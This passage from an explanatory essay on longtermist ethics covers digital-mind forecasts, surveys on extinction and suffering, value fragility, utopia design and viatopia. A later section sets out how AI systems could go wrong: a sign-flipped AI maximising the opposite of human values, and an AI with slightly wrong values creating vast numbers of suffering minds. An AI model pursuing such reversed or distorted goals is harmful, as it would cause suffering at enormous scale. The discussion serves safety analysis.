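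The average number of digital minds across possible futures can be much higher than the median. If there is a 99% chance of 5 billion digital minds and a 1% chance of 10 trillion, the median is 5 billion, but the average is about 105 billion, almost all of it from the unlikely case. In Shiller's estimates, simulated beings and replacements for office workers contribute most to the average, while companions and other consumer products dominate at the median. Simulations therefore deserve more attention from anyone worried about the worst futures than their place in the median forecast implies.

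The totals also depend on how Shiller counts minds. If one model on one group of chips acts as a virtual friend to a hundred people, Shiller counts a hundred minds. In some calculations, Shiller weights systems by how mind-like they are. Each of five traits gets a score from 1 to 3, and a system's weight is its total score squared, then divided by 225, so that full marks give a weight of 1. Squaring makes a total of 10 count about twice as much as a total of 7, which reflects Shiller's view that the traits reinforce one another. But a system with the lowest score on every trait still has a weight of about 0.11, so nine billion such systems would count as much as a billion with full marks.

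Caviola and Saad's median participant expected digital minds to match the welfare capacity of a trillion humans within ten years. Shiller's upper range is far below a trillion digital minds, but both could be right if each mind has a much greater capacity for welfare than a human. Ten billion minds would each need 100 times human capacity to match a trillion humans. Most of the experts doubted that minds with more than 1,000 times human capacity would matter much so soon, but that doesn't rule out a factor of 100. The forecasts also differ in their assumptions, since the experts had to assume a conscious machine by 2040 and Shiller did not.

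### Whether human survival is good in expectation

Population forecasts for 2050 cover only the start of a future that might last millions of years. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) argued that preventing human extinction does good on average over the futures that might follow. They assumed that what happens billions of years from now matters, that people should act on the moral preferences they would have after careful reflection, and that adding a being is good if its welfare is positive and bad if its welfare is negative.

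Brauner and Grosse-Holz mainly argued that the descendants of humanity who shape the future will probably know more than people today, reason better and have more time to deliberate. They therefore expected these descendants to care about others in ways that people today would mostly endorse on reflection, and to have the technology to act on that concern. Even powerless minds might fare well on balance, because those in power would put more effort into creating happiness than suffering.

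Brauner and Grosse-Holz also gave reasons to prevent extinction to readers who think survival would produce too much suffering. If humans died out, another species might settle the same part of the universe and treat sentient beings worse. Surviving humans could help animals that suffer in the wild, on Earth or elsewhere. And efforts to prevent extinction often encourage international cooperation and help prevent smaller disasters.

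Suffering-focused critics reject the assumption that enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering. They cite what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called the Very Repugnant Conclusion. In one hypothetical world, a billion people each have a welfare of 100 and never suffer. In a second, 10 billion people live in torment at −100, while 2 trillion others have lives barely worth living, at 1 each. The totals are 10¹¹ for the first world and 2 × 10¹² − 10¹², or 10¹², for the second. Adding up welfare therefore makes the second world ten times as good, which many people find impossible to accept.

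Giving suffering more weight doesn't solve this problem. If suffering counts a thousand times as much, the torment subtracts 10¹⁵, and a little more than a quadrillion barely good lives again make the second world better. The critics therefore favour views on which nothing can outweigh extreme suffering. A defender of adding up welfare can answer that nobody can picture a quadrillion lives, so intuitions about them are unreliable. The critics accept this as a reason for doubt, but they also suspect an opposite bias, because evolution favours creatures that consider life worth living whatever it contains.

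The two sides also disagree about what careful reflection would lead future people to do. Wiser and better-informed people might still want to spread life as widely as possible, and could accept a great deal of suffering to do so. In that case, Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument shows that the future will match what its inhabitants value, but not that it will contain little suffering. Another difficulty is that, as Althaus and Gloor point out, good outcomes may have to meet more conditions than bad ones. If so, a future that gets only some things right may contain little of what makes life good but all of its suffering.

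Whether something worse would replace humans matters most to those who expect a human future to be bad. Let p be the probability that another species settles space if humans die out, and let x be how many times worse that would be than human settlement. If the harm from human settlement is 1, the expected harm from extinction is px, so survival is less bad only if x is greater than 1/p. The replacement must be more than twice as bad if p is 50%, and more than ten times as bad if p is 10%. The true threshold is probably somewhat higher, because a new species on Earth might take millions of years to evolve and aliens might take longer to arrive, which would leave less of the universe within their reach.

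The argument about helping wild animals also depends heavily on one guess. In a rough calculation, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assumed that future agents would spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic aims as on opposite ones. A critic who accepts all their other figures but thinks the ratio is at most 10 concludes instead that human survival creates more suffering than it relieves. Spreading wildlife could also cancel the benefit. A one-in-a-million chance of filling a million planets with animals adds, on average, as many suffering animals as one Earth contains.

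Even so, the critics do not favour making extinction more likely. They argue that trying to do so would discredit concern for suffering, betray people with other values and risk disasters that humanity survives in a worse state. They conclude that people should put more effort into improving the future and less into preventing extinction.

Jacy reached a similar conclusion without giving suffering extra weight. Jacy counts a unit of suffering as exactly as bad as a unit of happiness is good, and values creating a happy being as much as making an existing one equally happier. Jacy's doubts are therefore mainly about facts, such as whether most future minds will be able to protect their own interests, which makes them harder for a classical utilitarian to dismiss.

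Jacy scored the strength of each argument for and against a good future, then combined these scores, or other people's, in various ways. The result was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages show how much the result depends on whose scores one uses and how one combines them, not how likely good and bad futures are. Jacy advises readers to take such estimates with "golf balls of salt". Still, getting a strongly positive result from the same arguments would require quite different scores.

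A third position is that nobody can know whether the far future's total value is positive. In *Axiological Cluelessness*, Kruus (2025) distinguishes a strong form of this ignorance, in which people have no evidence either way, from a weak form, in which they have some evidence but too little to ignore their uncertainty. Kruus cites Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of experts' political predictions fell towards chance within five years, and notes that the International Monetary Fund's main economic forecasts extend only two years ahead. By contrast, estimates of the value of survival often assume that people will have good lives for between 100 million and 10 billion years.

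If good and bad futures of equal size are equally likely, they cancel out, and preventing extinction has no expected long-term value. But a tiny imbalance can matter if the future is large enough. Suppose good futures have a probability of 50.0001% and equally large bad ones 49.9999%, a difference of two in a million. With 10¹⁴ future lives, lowering extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth two good lives, far fewer than a health charity might save with the same money. With 10²⁴ future lives, the same reduction would be worth 20 billion. The choice between reducing extinction risk and funding the charity then depends on a guess about population size and on a difference in probability too small to measure.

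Some judgements about the far future can have value even though forecasts of elections and economies are poor. Physicists can predict the fate of the Sun, and some motives, such as wanting to avoid one's own pain, may be very durable. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument depends on a claim about how much the powerful will care for the powerless, and no one has tested such a claim over even a thousand years.

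### Published probabilities of s-risks

Few writers give a numerical estimate for s-risks themselves. The closest published figures are personal judgements, and each measures something else. In 2022, Soares put the chance of Strong Dystopia below 0.5% in every scenario considered, but that category contains only futures about as bad as physics allows, and many s-risks would be much less bad. Saad's 2023 estimates imply a 45% chance of large-scale conscious simulations, but the simulated minds could be happy. Jacy's 30% is a share of scoring methods, and Caviola and Saad's 20% is a share of respondents.

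Averaging these figures would be meaningless. They could all be right, because large simulations might be likely while simulations full of extreme suffering are very unlikely, so a reader who sees "30%" in one place and "0.5%" in another can't tell whether the writers disagree. A useful forecast would have to set a threshold, such as more than 10¹⁹ years of severe suffering by some date, and separate the chance that conscious machines are possible from the chance that people mistreat them.

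### How the public judges extinction

Surveys can measure what people think about outcomes described to them. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. On average, participants expected that if humanity survived, its future would be about as good as the present. Those who expected a better future tended to consider extinction worse, with a correlation of 0.51.

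Schubert and colleagues then tested whether people consider extinction uniquely bad, using a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. These participants then said which difference was greater: between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% dead and everyone dead. People who think mainly about the victims will choose the first, because 80% is more than the remaining 20%, while those who think mainly about the lost future will choose the second, because humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe.

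Different groups of participants received different versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, participants read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived. In the last, unless everyone died, humanity would reach a utopia, a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. The table shows the share who considered extinction uniquely bad, out of those who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

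| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples contained 1,251 British participants, 855 Americans, 196 students and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. In the two public samples, every increase over the basic question was statistically significant except the one for sterilisation among Americans. Including the British participants who ranked the outcomes differently lowers the shares who called extinction uniquely bad to 19% for the basic question and 67% for the utopia, so excluding them doesn't explain the increase.

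The comparison between the reminder and the utopia version is the most relevant to judgements about bad futures. Both directed attention to the long term, but only in the utopia version were participants told that it would be good. In Britain, the share was 50% with the reminder and 77% with the utopia version. Part of that increase may come from two other differences. Participants given the reminder were told that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe, while those given the utopia version were told that it would, and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Even so, the results strongly suggest that the public's judgement of extinction depends on what people think it would prevent.

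None of the five versions described a bad future. If expecting a good future makes extinction seem worse, expecting a terrible one might make it seem better, but people might also refuse to prefer extinction however bad survival would be. An experiment could test this by keeping Parfit's three outcomes and replacing the utopia with a permanent tyranny, or with a civilisation that runs trillions of suffering minds.

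*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of two American samples, in 2022 and 2024, and a Chinese sample in 2023. Across the three samples, 66% to 70% said that extinction within about a century would be bad, 7% to 9% said good, and 21% to 27% said neither. The median estimate of its probability was 5% in the United States and 15% in China. When Americans ranked eight social problems by importance, extinction came sixth, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

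Coleman and colleagues also tried to make participants think harder about scale. They asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should become society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%, but it fell to 9.5% among people who had first answered the same question about the death of a city of a million people. Neither this exercise nor ten to fifteen minutes of training in multiplying a probability by the size of a harm changed how participants ranked extinction against other problems.

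### How much happiness people require

In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues asked Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some of whom constantly feel as if they were falling in love while the others constantly feel as if they were being tortured. Participants then stated what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better for this world to exist than not to exist. The average answer was 76%, or about three happy people for every unhappy one. Another group answered the same question about the share of happy time in a person's life, and their average answer was 75%.

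Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so these answers could be compatible with giving equal weight to equally intense feelings. A later study therefore used mild feelings and told participants that the happiness and suffering were exactly equal in intensity. The average share of happy people that participants required fell to 62%, or about 1.6 happy people for every unhappy one. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants gave either 50% or 51%, in line with classical utilitarianism.

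When participants rated combinations of mild and extreme feelings, the answers changed in the direction one would expect:

| Happy people feel | Unhappy people feel | Average share who must be happy |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme happiness | Mild suffering | 62% |
| Mild happiness | Mild suffering | 65% |
| Extreme happiness | Extreme suffering | 72% |
| Mild happiness | Extreme suffering | 82% |

These averages may make strong concern about suffering look rarer than it is. If one participant says 51% and another says 99%, the average is 75%, or a ratio of three to one. But the first participant's ratio is about one to one and the second's is 99 to one. A percentage can't go above 100, so even a participant who thinks nothing can outweigh torture can raise the average only slightly.

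The wording of the question matters even more. In a pilot study, 172 participants considered pressing a button that would create a world with 10 people who generally suffer and some number who are generally happy. The median participant required 1,000 happy people, a ratio of 100 to one. *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, cites this result as evidence that people might demand a similar ratio before settling space, though it acknowledges that nobody has asked them directly. Pressing the button makes a person responsible for the victims, which may explain much of the gap between 100 to one and three to one. In a pilot by other researchers, 14 people were asked about a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and others equally intense pleasure. All but one said that no number of beneficiaries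 would be enough.

In another study, Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people about adding one person to a world of a million people whose lives were neutral. Participants judged that adding someone with a life of bliss made the world better, and that adding someone with a life of misery made it worse by about the same amount. They therefore rejected the procreation asymmetry, on which only the miserable life would matter. They also gave no sign of the extra weight on suffering that appeared in the other studies, which had surprised the researchers.

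A commenter on the forum post *The psychology of population ethics* suspected that respondents had been thinking about how the new person would affect parents or society. The study partly supports this objection, since participants slightly favoured adding even a person whose life was exactly neutral. But the balance between bliss and misery remained after the researchers allowed for that preference. People may apply different standards to a whole world than to one additional life.

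In later studies, participants preferred to add new suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised average welfare, which is hard to defend on any theory that counts suffering as bad. When the researchers prompted them to reflect, participants gave more weight to total welfare. People's first reactions to such questions are therefore a poor guide even to their own considered answers.

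### Applying survey answers to actual futures

Surveys and expert forecasts can conflict even when everyone agrees about the facts. Suppose that 60% of digital minds are mildly happy and 40% are unhappy to the same degree. If happiness and suffering count equally, total welfare is positive, so an expert could correctly forecast a good outcome. Yet this population falls just short of the 62% that the average participant required, and far short of the ratio in the button question. Caviola and Saad's panel leaned slightly towards positive welfare, but we can't tell whether the public would judge the same future good without knowing what mixture of happiness and suffering the experts had in mind.

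Daniel's universe, one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness, falls almost exactly on the line participants drew when weighing love against torture. It would be clearly good by the standard they applied to equally intense mild feelings, but terrible by that of the button question, because it has only three happy beings for each unhappy one instead of a hundred. The Center on Long-Term Risk's future, with ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one, easily meets all three standards and fails only for people who think nothing can outweigh the suffering.

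*Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the public's asymmetry to the present world. It combines the survey results with life evaluations from the World Happiness Report and finds that the total for humanity is negative. This method is questionable because the survey participants compared love with torture, while respondents to the World Happiness Report place their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. Most people in the middle of the ladder are not enduring anything like torture. Researchers also disagree about which step marks a life not worth living, and the sign of the total depends on which step is chosen.

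Survey results matter more on some moral views than on others. If some outcomes are worse whatever anyone thinks, a majority can be wrong, as majorities were about slavery. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument gives more weight to people's preferences, but only to those they would have after reflection, and a ten-minute questionnaire mostly records first reactions. Schubert and colleagues found that participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to consider extinction uniquely bad. Reflection may lead people to that view, or these participants may differ in other ways that explain the result.

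Participants in these studies also judged worlds full of people, but the worst futures might be full of software. In *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, Caviola (2025) reports that the public is largely sceptical that AI can feel, and warns that these opinions may change easily because the subject is unfamiliar. Someone certain that software feels nothing would value a civilisation of 8 trillion suffering digital minds the same as an empty universe, however much weight they put on human suffering. If they changed their mind about software, they would rank the two differently without any change in their moral values.

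## Why writers want the good future described concretely

Surveys describe a future in a sentence or two, and people discussing the long term are often vaguer, saying only that humanity survives or flourishes. Several writers object that such descriptions leave out too much. A future can contain almost everything people would want and still be worth very little, or less than nothing, because of one thing the description doesn't mention.

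### One missing ingredient

Yudkowsky made the best-known version of this argument in *Value is Fragile* (2009). The essay claims that the future will hold almost nothing of worth unless something with detailed human values shapes it. To show why, Yudkowsky imagines minds that each lack a single human value:

- A mind without boredom finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach.
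- A mind that wants pleasant feelings, but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, feels that it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend. It has done none of these things.
- A mind that puts no value on experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible.

Yudkowsky has compared this to dialing a phone number. Someone who gets nine of the ten digits right doesn't reach a person 90% similar to the one they wanted.

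Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would not necessarily see endless repetition as pointless, because human boredom is only one solution to the general problem of dividing time between looking for better options and using the best one found so far. A mind built to maximise something could explore briefly and efficiently, then repeat its best option for ever, and this would not be a mistake by the standard of its goals. Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with incomprehensible pleasures and projects, but he thinks it will exist only if something that values it works to bring it about.

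*On the fragility of values* replies that values are fragile only while somebody is writing them down. Suppose U measures everything people value, and W measures an unrelated goal and always lies between zero and one. A machine that maximises U + W will never give up more than one unit of U, because W can't make up for a larger loss. If the best possible world scores a million on U, the extra goal does almost no harm. Adding a small wrong goal is therefore much safer than leaving out a right one, and this if anything strengthens the case for a full description. A commenter on the essay disputed the danger of omissions, arguing that a mind that doesn't value autonomy for its own sake might still produce plenty of it because it is useful. The commenter's analogy was that modern economies emit vast amounts of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximise it.

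The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that the theoretical reasons for thinking that value is fragile also apply between humans. If any small difference in values ruins a future that someone optimises hard enough, a future shaped by a person's neighbour could be nearly as worthless to that person as one shaped by a machine. People who find that conclusion absurd have a reason to doubt the argument, unless they can show that human values are similar enough to avoid it.

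None of Yudkowsky's three minds creates suffering. The futures they create are empty or monotonous, so the argument supports the claim that a future could be worth almost nothing, but not that it could be worth less than nothing.

### Multiplying the ingredients

Moorhouse and MacAskill express a similar idea as a toy model. They multiply N factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, to get the value of a future:

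V = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_N

Each factor is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the factors are independent. A single factor averages 1/2, so the product of N factors averages 1/2^N. With five factors, that is 1/32, or about 0.03. According to Forethought, a future better than three quarters of the others scores 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48.

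A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth averages 0.73, but its value, the product of the five scores, is only 0.03. To reach a value of 0.5, a future needs about 0.87 on all five. Forethought compares this to personal wellbeing. Someone might have good friends, interesting work and plenty of money, but also severe depression or constant pain. On Forethought's account, their life is still going very well, but their overall wellbeing might be much closer to the median person's than to that of people who do well on everything.

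The result depends on the factors being independent and multiplied together. If the value of a future were the average of its factors, the typical future would score 0.5. The factors might also rise and fall together, for example because wise institutions improve all of them. If all five always had the same score, the average value would be 1/6, more than five times the average for independent factors.

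No future in Forethought's model is worse than extinction, which has a value of zero, because none of the model's five factors can be negative. If one factor, the welfare of digital minds, could instead be anything from −1 to 1, half of all futures would be worse than extinction. Extinction is also zero on the scale built from gambles. In the table, the best feasible future is the one at the 99.9th percentile of each version of the model.

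| Version of the model | Average value | Futures worth at least half the best feasible one | Futures worse than extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent factors | 0.03 | 1.5% | None |
| Five factors that always match | 0.17 | 13% | None |
| Five independent factors, one of which can be negative | 0 | 1.1% | 50% |

The 50% follows from the range. If digital welfare ran from −0.1 to 1, only one future in eleven would be worse than extinction. Higher scores on the other factors make a negative future worse. If digital welfare is −0.5 and the other four factors are all 0.5, the total is −0.03. If the other four are all 0.9, it is −0.33. This makes sense for size, duration and technological power, since each allows more suffering, but it makes little sense for art or political freedom, which don't make anyone else's pain worse. The model also breaks down if two factors can be negative,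 because two negative scores multiply to give a positive one. So it illustrates how one very bad factor can make an otherwise excellent future worse than extinction, but it isn't a general theory of value.

### Hidden flaws in common-sense utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill apply this idea to common-sense utopia, the future in which a hundred billion people are free and wonderfully happy. They look for flaws that its inhabitants might never notice and find several besides its small size.

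If people own digital minds like any other software, the ownership might be wrong even if the minds enjoy their work. If death is bad in itself, switching them off or heavily altering them could be a moral disaster on an enormous scale. Giving them full rights is also risky, because they would soon outnumber human voters and control how society is run. If human values have some special importance, almost everything worthwhile would then be lost.

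Philosophers also disagree about whether a good life consists of pleasant experience, getting what one wants, or goods such as friendship and knowledge. This rarely matters in practice today, since health, education and money help under all of these theories. But a civilisation that can design new minds has to choose between, say, minds built to feel happy and people with difficult, accomplished lives. If it fills a galaxy with the kind of life one theory considers ideal, another theory may judge the galaxy wasted.

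Settling space raises similar problems. If whoever reaches a star first can claim it, a few people unusually willing to grab resources may end up with most of them. If everyone gets an equal share, some will squander theirs or use it to do harm. Some environmentalists and people mainly concerned about suffering want to leave most of the cosmos untouched, while others think an empty planet is a lost opportunity.

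A society can also go wrong while trying to avoid such errors. It might keep the values of the early twenty-first century and miss centuries of moral progress, or let its values drift until they are worthless. It might also become so anxious about mistakes that it suppresses the freedom it needs to improve. If a society faces five such choices and has an independent 70% chance of getting each one right, it has a 17% chance of getting them all right.

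Forethought suggests that utopia seems closer than it is because people often believe their lives would be nearly perfect if they had one more thing, then raise their expectations once they get it. A civilisation might do the same repeatedly, and eventually conclude that the best future was much further away than it first thought. But people also stop noticing improvements that are still making their lives better, so a civilisation's later dissatisfaction could be misleading too.

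### What detailed descriptions are for

If a single omission can matter so much, one response is to describe good futures in more detail. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* that people who think only about how badly things could go will make skewed decisions and may not feel how much is at stake. If every utopia sounds absurd, people may be tempted to dismiss the long-term future and think only about the next few years. The surveys described earlier provide some evidence for this, since many more people considered extinction uniquely bad when they read that survival would lead to a utopia.

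Karnofsky looked for an academic field that studies what a much better society might be like and found only Utopian Studies, which grew out of literary criticism. At its annual conference, people talked a lot about dystopia and often used "utopian" as an insult. Economists have written a large literature on how to run auctions, and Karnofsky thinks the question of where society is heading in the long run deserves at least a few dozen serious papers.

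In his writing on "fun theory", Yudkowsky tries to work out what people would enjoy in a much better world. *31 Laws of Fun* (Yudkowsky, 2009) advises authors to imagine an ordinary day in the life of someone who has lived in utopia for a while. An exhausted peasant would be delighted to hear that he never has to work again, but he may be bored two months later. In Yudkowsky's view, life should contain hard challenges in place of drudgery, and it should keep getting better in ways that people can't fully predict. People should also not have to compete with vastly superior beings. Contrary to a common assumption, more choice can make life worse, since a person surrounded by dangerous temptations has to resist them every time.

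The AI researcher Richard Ngo sorts possible improvements into those to individual lives, to relationships, and to humanity as a whole. Ngo thinks enthusiasts for human enhancement focus too much on individual traits such as happiness, intelligence and lifespan, although most people say their relationships are what make life meaningful. Ngo imagines a society that is as good at ending loneliness as ours has been at solving engineering problems. Many visions of the future omit relationships, which is an example of the missing-ingredient problem, and writing a longer list of improvements is one way to find what is missing.

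In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes what powerful AI might do for health, mental health, poverty, government and work within five to ten years. He expects many of the details to be wrong, but thinks a concrete vision moves a discussion forward more than a cautious, abstract one. He also thinks that fear alone won't persuade rivals to cooperate, and that people need something to hope for.

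Detail makes a vision of a good future easier to criticise. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as a new way to edit genes, drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as frequent. A biologist can dispute either figure. Amodei also wants a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain military superiority while offering a share of the benefits to other countries that support its strategy. Many readers will object to this plan, but they would have found nothing to dispute in a promise that AI will benefit everyone. Amodei says he is much less confident about politics than about biology. He also acknowledges that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise AI, which is a reason for readers to examine the details more closely.

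Amodei suspects that many different attempts to imagine a good world would produce roughly the same one, because ideas such as fairness, cooperation and autonomy are hard to argue against. That is plausible for curing diseases and ending hunger, but less so for the questions Moorhouse and MacAskill raise, since people who agree that children shouldn't die of malaria may still disagree completely about what to do with a distant galaxy.

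### How "everyone is happy" can describe a terrible future

Suppose a society aims for a future in which everyone is happy and, by its own standard, succeeds. Its hundred billion citizens each enjoy one unit of welfare a year. A trillion digital workers run its factories and homes, and they suffer, at −0.2 units a year each. The law treats the workers as equipment, so nobody counts them as part of "everyone". The citizens' welfare adds up to 100 billion units a year and the workers' to −200 billion. The total is −100 billion, so on a simple sum the society is worse than an empty planet.

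A more concrete goal rules this out by requiring that no being that may be able to feel, including software, lives in distress it can't end, and that independent inspectors can examine any program to check. The vague goal has other loopholes. A government could meet it by killing anyone who became unhappy, and a universe with nobody in it would meet it automatically.

The rule about who counts and how to check excludes the bad future here. Pages of detail about the citizens' gardens, music and friendships would have made the society more vivid without revealing what was wrong with it. Common-sense utopia does specify minimal suffering among animals and digital minds, which is much of the reason its value stays above zero. Even then, a very small amount of suffering per mind could add up to a large total if there were enough minds, and a description can't exclude disasters that its author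 didn't think of.

### Dull, uniform and alien

Karnofsky wants people to discuss utopia, but also explains why detailed utopias usually fail to attract them. Such utopias tend to seem dull because people get meaning, jokes and friendships partly from conflict and difficulty. They seem uniform because an author can describe only a few ways of life, each of which suits only a minority. They seem alien because people value many things about their present lives that they could never list.

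Karnofsky's example is B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, in which people work about four hours a day, choose their own jobs, and spend the rest of their time on art, sport and music. Each of these features sounds like an improvement on ordinary life, but together they made Karnofsky picture fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain. The more specific customs, such as raising children communally and forbidding personal thanks, made his impression worse. Much of the horror in Huxley's *Brave New World* comes from the same qualities, in a society that is rich, peaceful and technologically advanced.

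Karnofsky asked several hundred people to rate short descriptions of utopias to find out whether they felt the same way. No description averaged as high as 4 on a five-point scale. The most popular one let people do whatever they liked as long as they didn't interfere with anyone else, and gave few details of how they lived. A utopia organised around government received very low ratings, even though most of the respondents were on the political left. Writers therefore face a dilemma, because a utopia built on freedom of choice offends few people but is hard to picture, while one that people can picture seems oppressive.

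These results show how people react to short descriptions, which may be a poor guide to how good the societies would be to live in. Karnofsky notes that a description of the present would probably have horrified most people a thousand years ago. This may be partly because societies usually change one step at a time, with different people making different choices. Many people today are about as casual about sex as Huxley's characters, but nobody forces the rest to give up monogamy.

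### Popper's objection to blueprints

Popper objected that detailed utopias are dangerous. *Popper's Critique of Utopianism and Defence of Negative Utilitarianism* (2018), a blog post, reconstructs his argument from three assumptions: people have different ultimate aims, and so different ideas of utopia; those aims conflict at least sometimes; and reason alone can't settle which is right. A movement determined to build its own utopia will therefore meet people it can't persuade, and will be drawn towards using force. Popper believed history supported this, but the argument is meant to show that the impulse to violence is inherent in such movements rather than a matter of bad luck.

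Popper preferred "piecemeal engineering", which means finding society's worst evils and fighting them one at a time. People can tell fairly reliably that others are suffering, and they are more likely to agree on ending a particular evil than on an ideal. Small reforms also suit what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* calls critical rationalism, the openness to criticism that Popper admired in science and wanted in politics. A government can reverse a failed reform, but it can't easily reverse the rebuilding of a whole society.

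Karnofsky replies that strong views about present policy carry the same danger. Some people would use unfair means to change current laws, yet few conclude that nobody should discuss what the law ought to be. Popper's argument counts against giving a state, or an AI, one detailed picture of the good life and the power to impose it. It is much weaker against publishing many incompatible pictures and letting people argue about them, which may even make it harder for any one picture to become official.

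### Futures too strange to recognise

A different worry is that any utopia people can describe today will be too small. Carlsmith distinguishes concrete utopias, which writers imagine in specific, human-scale terms, from sublime ones, which point to something beyond present understanding. He borrows an example from Bostrom, who imagined apes deciding whether to evolve into humans and listing plenty of bananas among the advantages. Humans do have plenty of bananas, but the apes would have missed nearly everything that matters about being human. To Carlsmith, many concrete utopias seem to make the same kind of mistake.

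A sublime utopia, one that nobody can imagine, can become empty because it gives people little to hope for. As a compromise between the sublime and the concrete, Carlsmith starts from the best moments in people's lives and supposes that experience could go much further in the same direction. He would leave the details to a wiser and safer civilisation, and thinks the main task now is to make sure that one can exist.

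*31 Laws of Fun* imagines Benjamin Franklin arriving in our time. Some things would delight him and others would disgust and frighten him, and Yudkowsky says this is because the world has improved. He concludes that a good description of the future should shock its own author. One commenter asked how anyone knows that Franklin would be wrong to be horrified, and another pointed out that nuclear weapons might horrify him for good reason. Moral progress and moral disaster can both cause shock, so shock is a poor test of either.

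In another of Carlsmith's examples, an enhanced version of a person shows their present self its ideal world, in which patterns of light bounce between tiny machines and compute something that the present self can't understand and that is probably not conscious. The alternative is a world of happy puppies, which the enhanced self insists would be a terrible mistake to choose. Trusting the enhanced self might fill the universe with something worthless, but refusing might mean rejecting the best future there is.

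### When a near miss is worse than a total failure

The strangeness of good futures matters less to people who mainly want to avoid terrible ones. For them, the most serious objection to detailed goals is that getting them almost right could be worse than getting them completely wrong. An AI that turns the universe into paperclips has no particular interest in minds, but one that almost shares human values would fill the universe with the kinds of creatures humans care about, and a small error in its values could make those creatures suffer.

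Tomasik gives two examples of such near misses. In the first, humans give an AI a perfect account of their values and tell it to maximise them, but a fault reverses the sign, so the AI creates the worst universe it can. Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic, but small slips have reversed meanings before. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to call a fraudulent email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the campaign chairman's account. In the second example, humans ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and it produces vast numbers of minds with depression or anxiety. They would suffer much less intensely than minds in a universe designed for torment, because the AI isn't trying to make them suffer.

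The risk of a near miss is close to zero if nobody tries to give an AI human values, and zero if someone tries and succeeds perfectly. It is highest somewhere in between, so more research could increase or reduce it, depending on which side of the peak humanity is on now.

Tomasik also explains why the danger is greatest for goals that aim to minimise something rare. If the future would otherwise contain one millionth of the greatest possible amount of suffering, an AI that opposes suffering can at best remove that millionth. If a reversed sign would make the AI create the maximum instead, giving it this goal does more harm than good whenever the chance of reversal is above one in a million. Tomasik considers the calculation simplistic and still thinks concern about suffering is probably helpful, at least among people who study these problems.

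In an entry for the website Arbital, last updated in 2017, Yudkowsky uses "hyperexistential risk" for any AI outcome worse than quick extinction followed by a universe of paperclips, and recommends keeping AI designs far from any that could produce one. If V stands for everything humans value, a machine that contains an exact description of V is one small error away from maximising −V. Yudkowsky therefore suggests that early advanced AI should carry out limited tasks and avoid side effects that its operators haven't approved, without representing human values in full. If operators need to label bad outcomes, they could give death and everything worse than death the same label, so that the machine never learns which outcomes people fear most.

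This is compatible with the lesson of *Value is Fragile* because the two apply to different stages. An AI that will shape the whole future needs all of human values, while an early AI that only has to do a particular job is safer without them. Neither point counts against publishing a detailed utopia for people to discuss, because an essay doesn't optimise anything.

Tomasik doubts that near misses are clearly the worst kind of failure. An AI with roughly human values might avoid torture, whereas one whose only goal is making paperclips would have no reason to avoid simulating agony if the simulations were useful. Some near misses also come from goals that are too vague. Tomasik describes a Buddhist tradition of freeing captive animals that has become a business. Believers order birds to release, and hunters wait nearby to recapture them. The goal of freeing birds permits this practice, which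 a goal of having fewer birds in cages would rule out.

### Viatopia

MacAskill has proposed a way to plan for a good future without describing it, which is to aim for "viatopia", an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares this to getting a good education as a teenager before knowing what you want to do, and to climbing to higher ground to look around when you are lost. Viatopia could take the form of the "long reflection", an earlier proposal by Ord and MacAskill for a stable period, safe from catastrophe, in which people work out what the best kind of society would be.

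MacAskill borrows from John Rawls, who identified "primary goods" such as health and freedom of thought, which rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill lists possible equivalents for a society:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological ability
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- a very low risk of catastrophe

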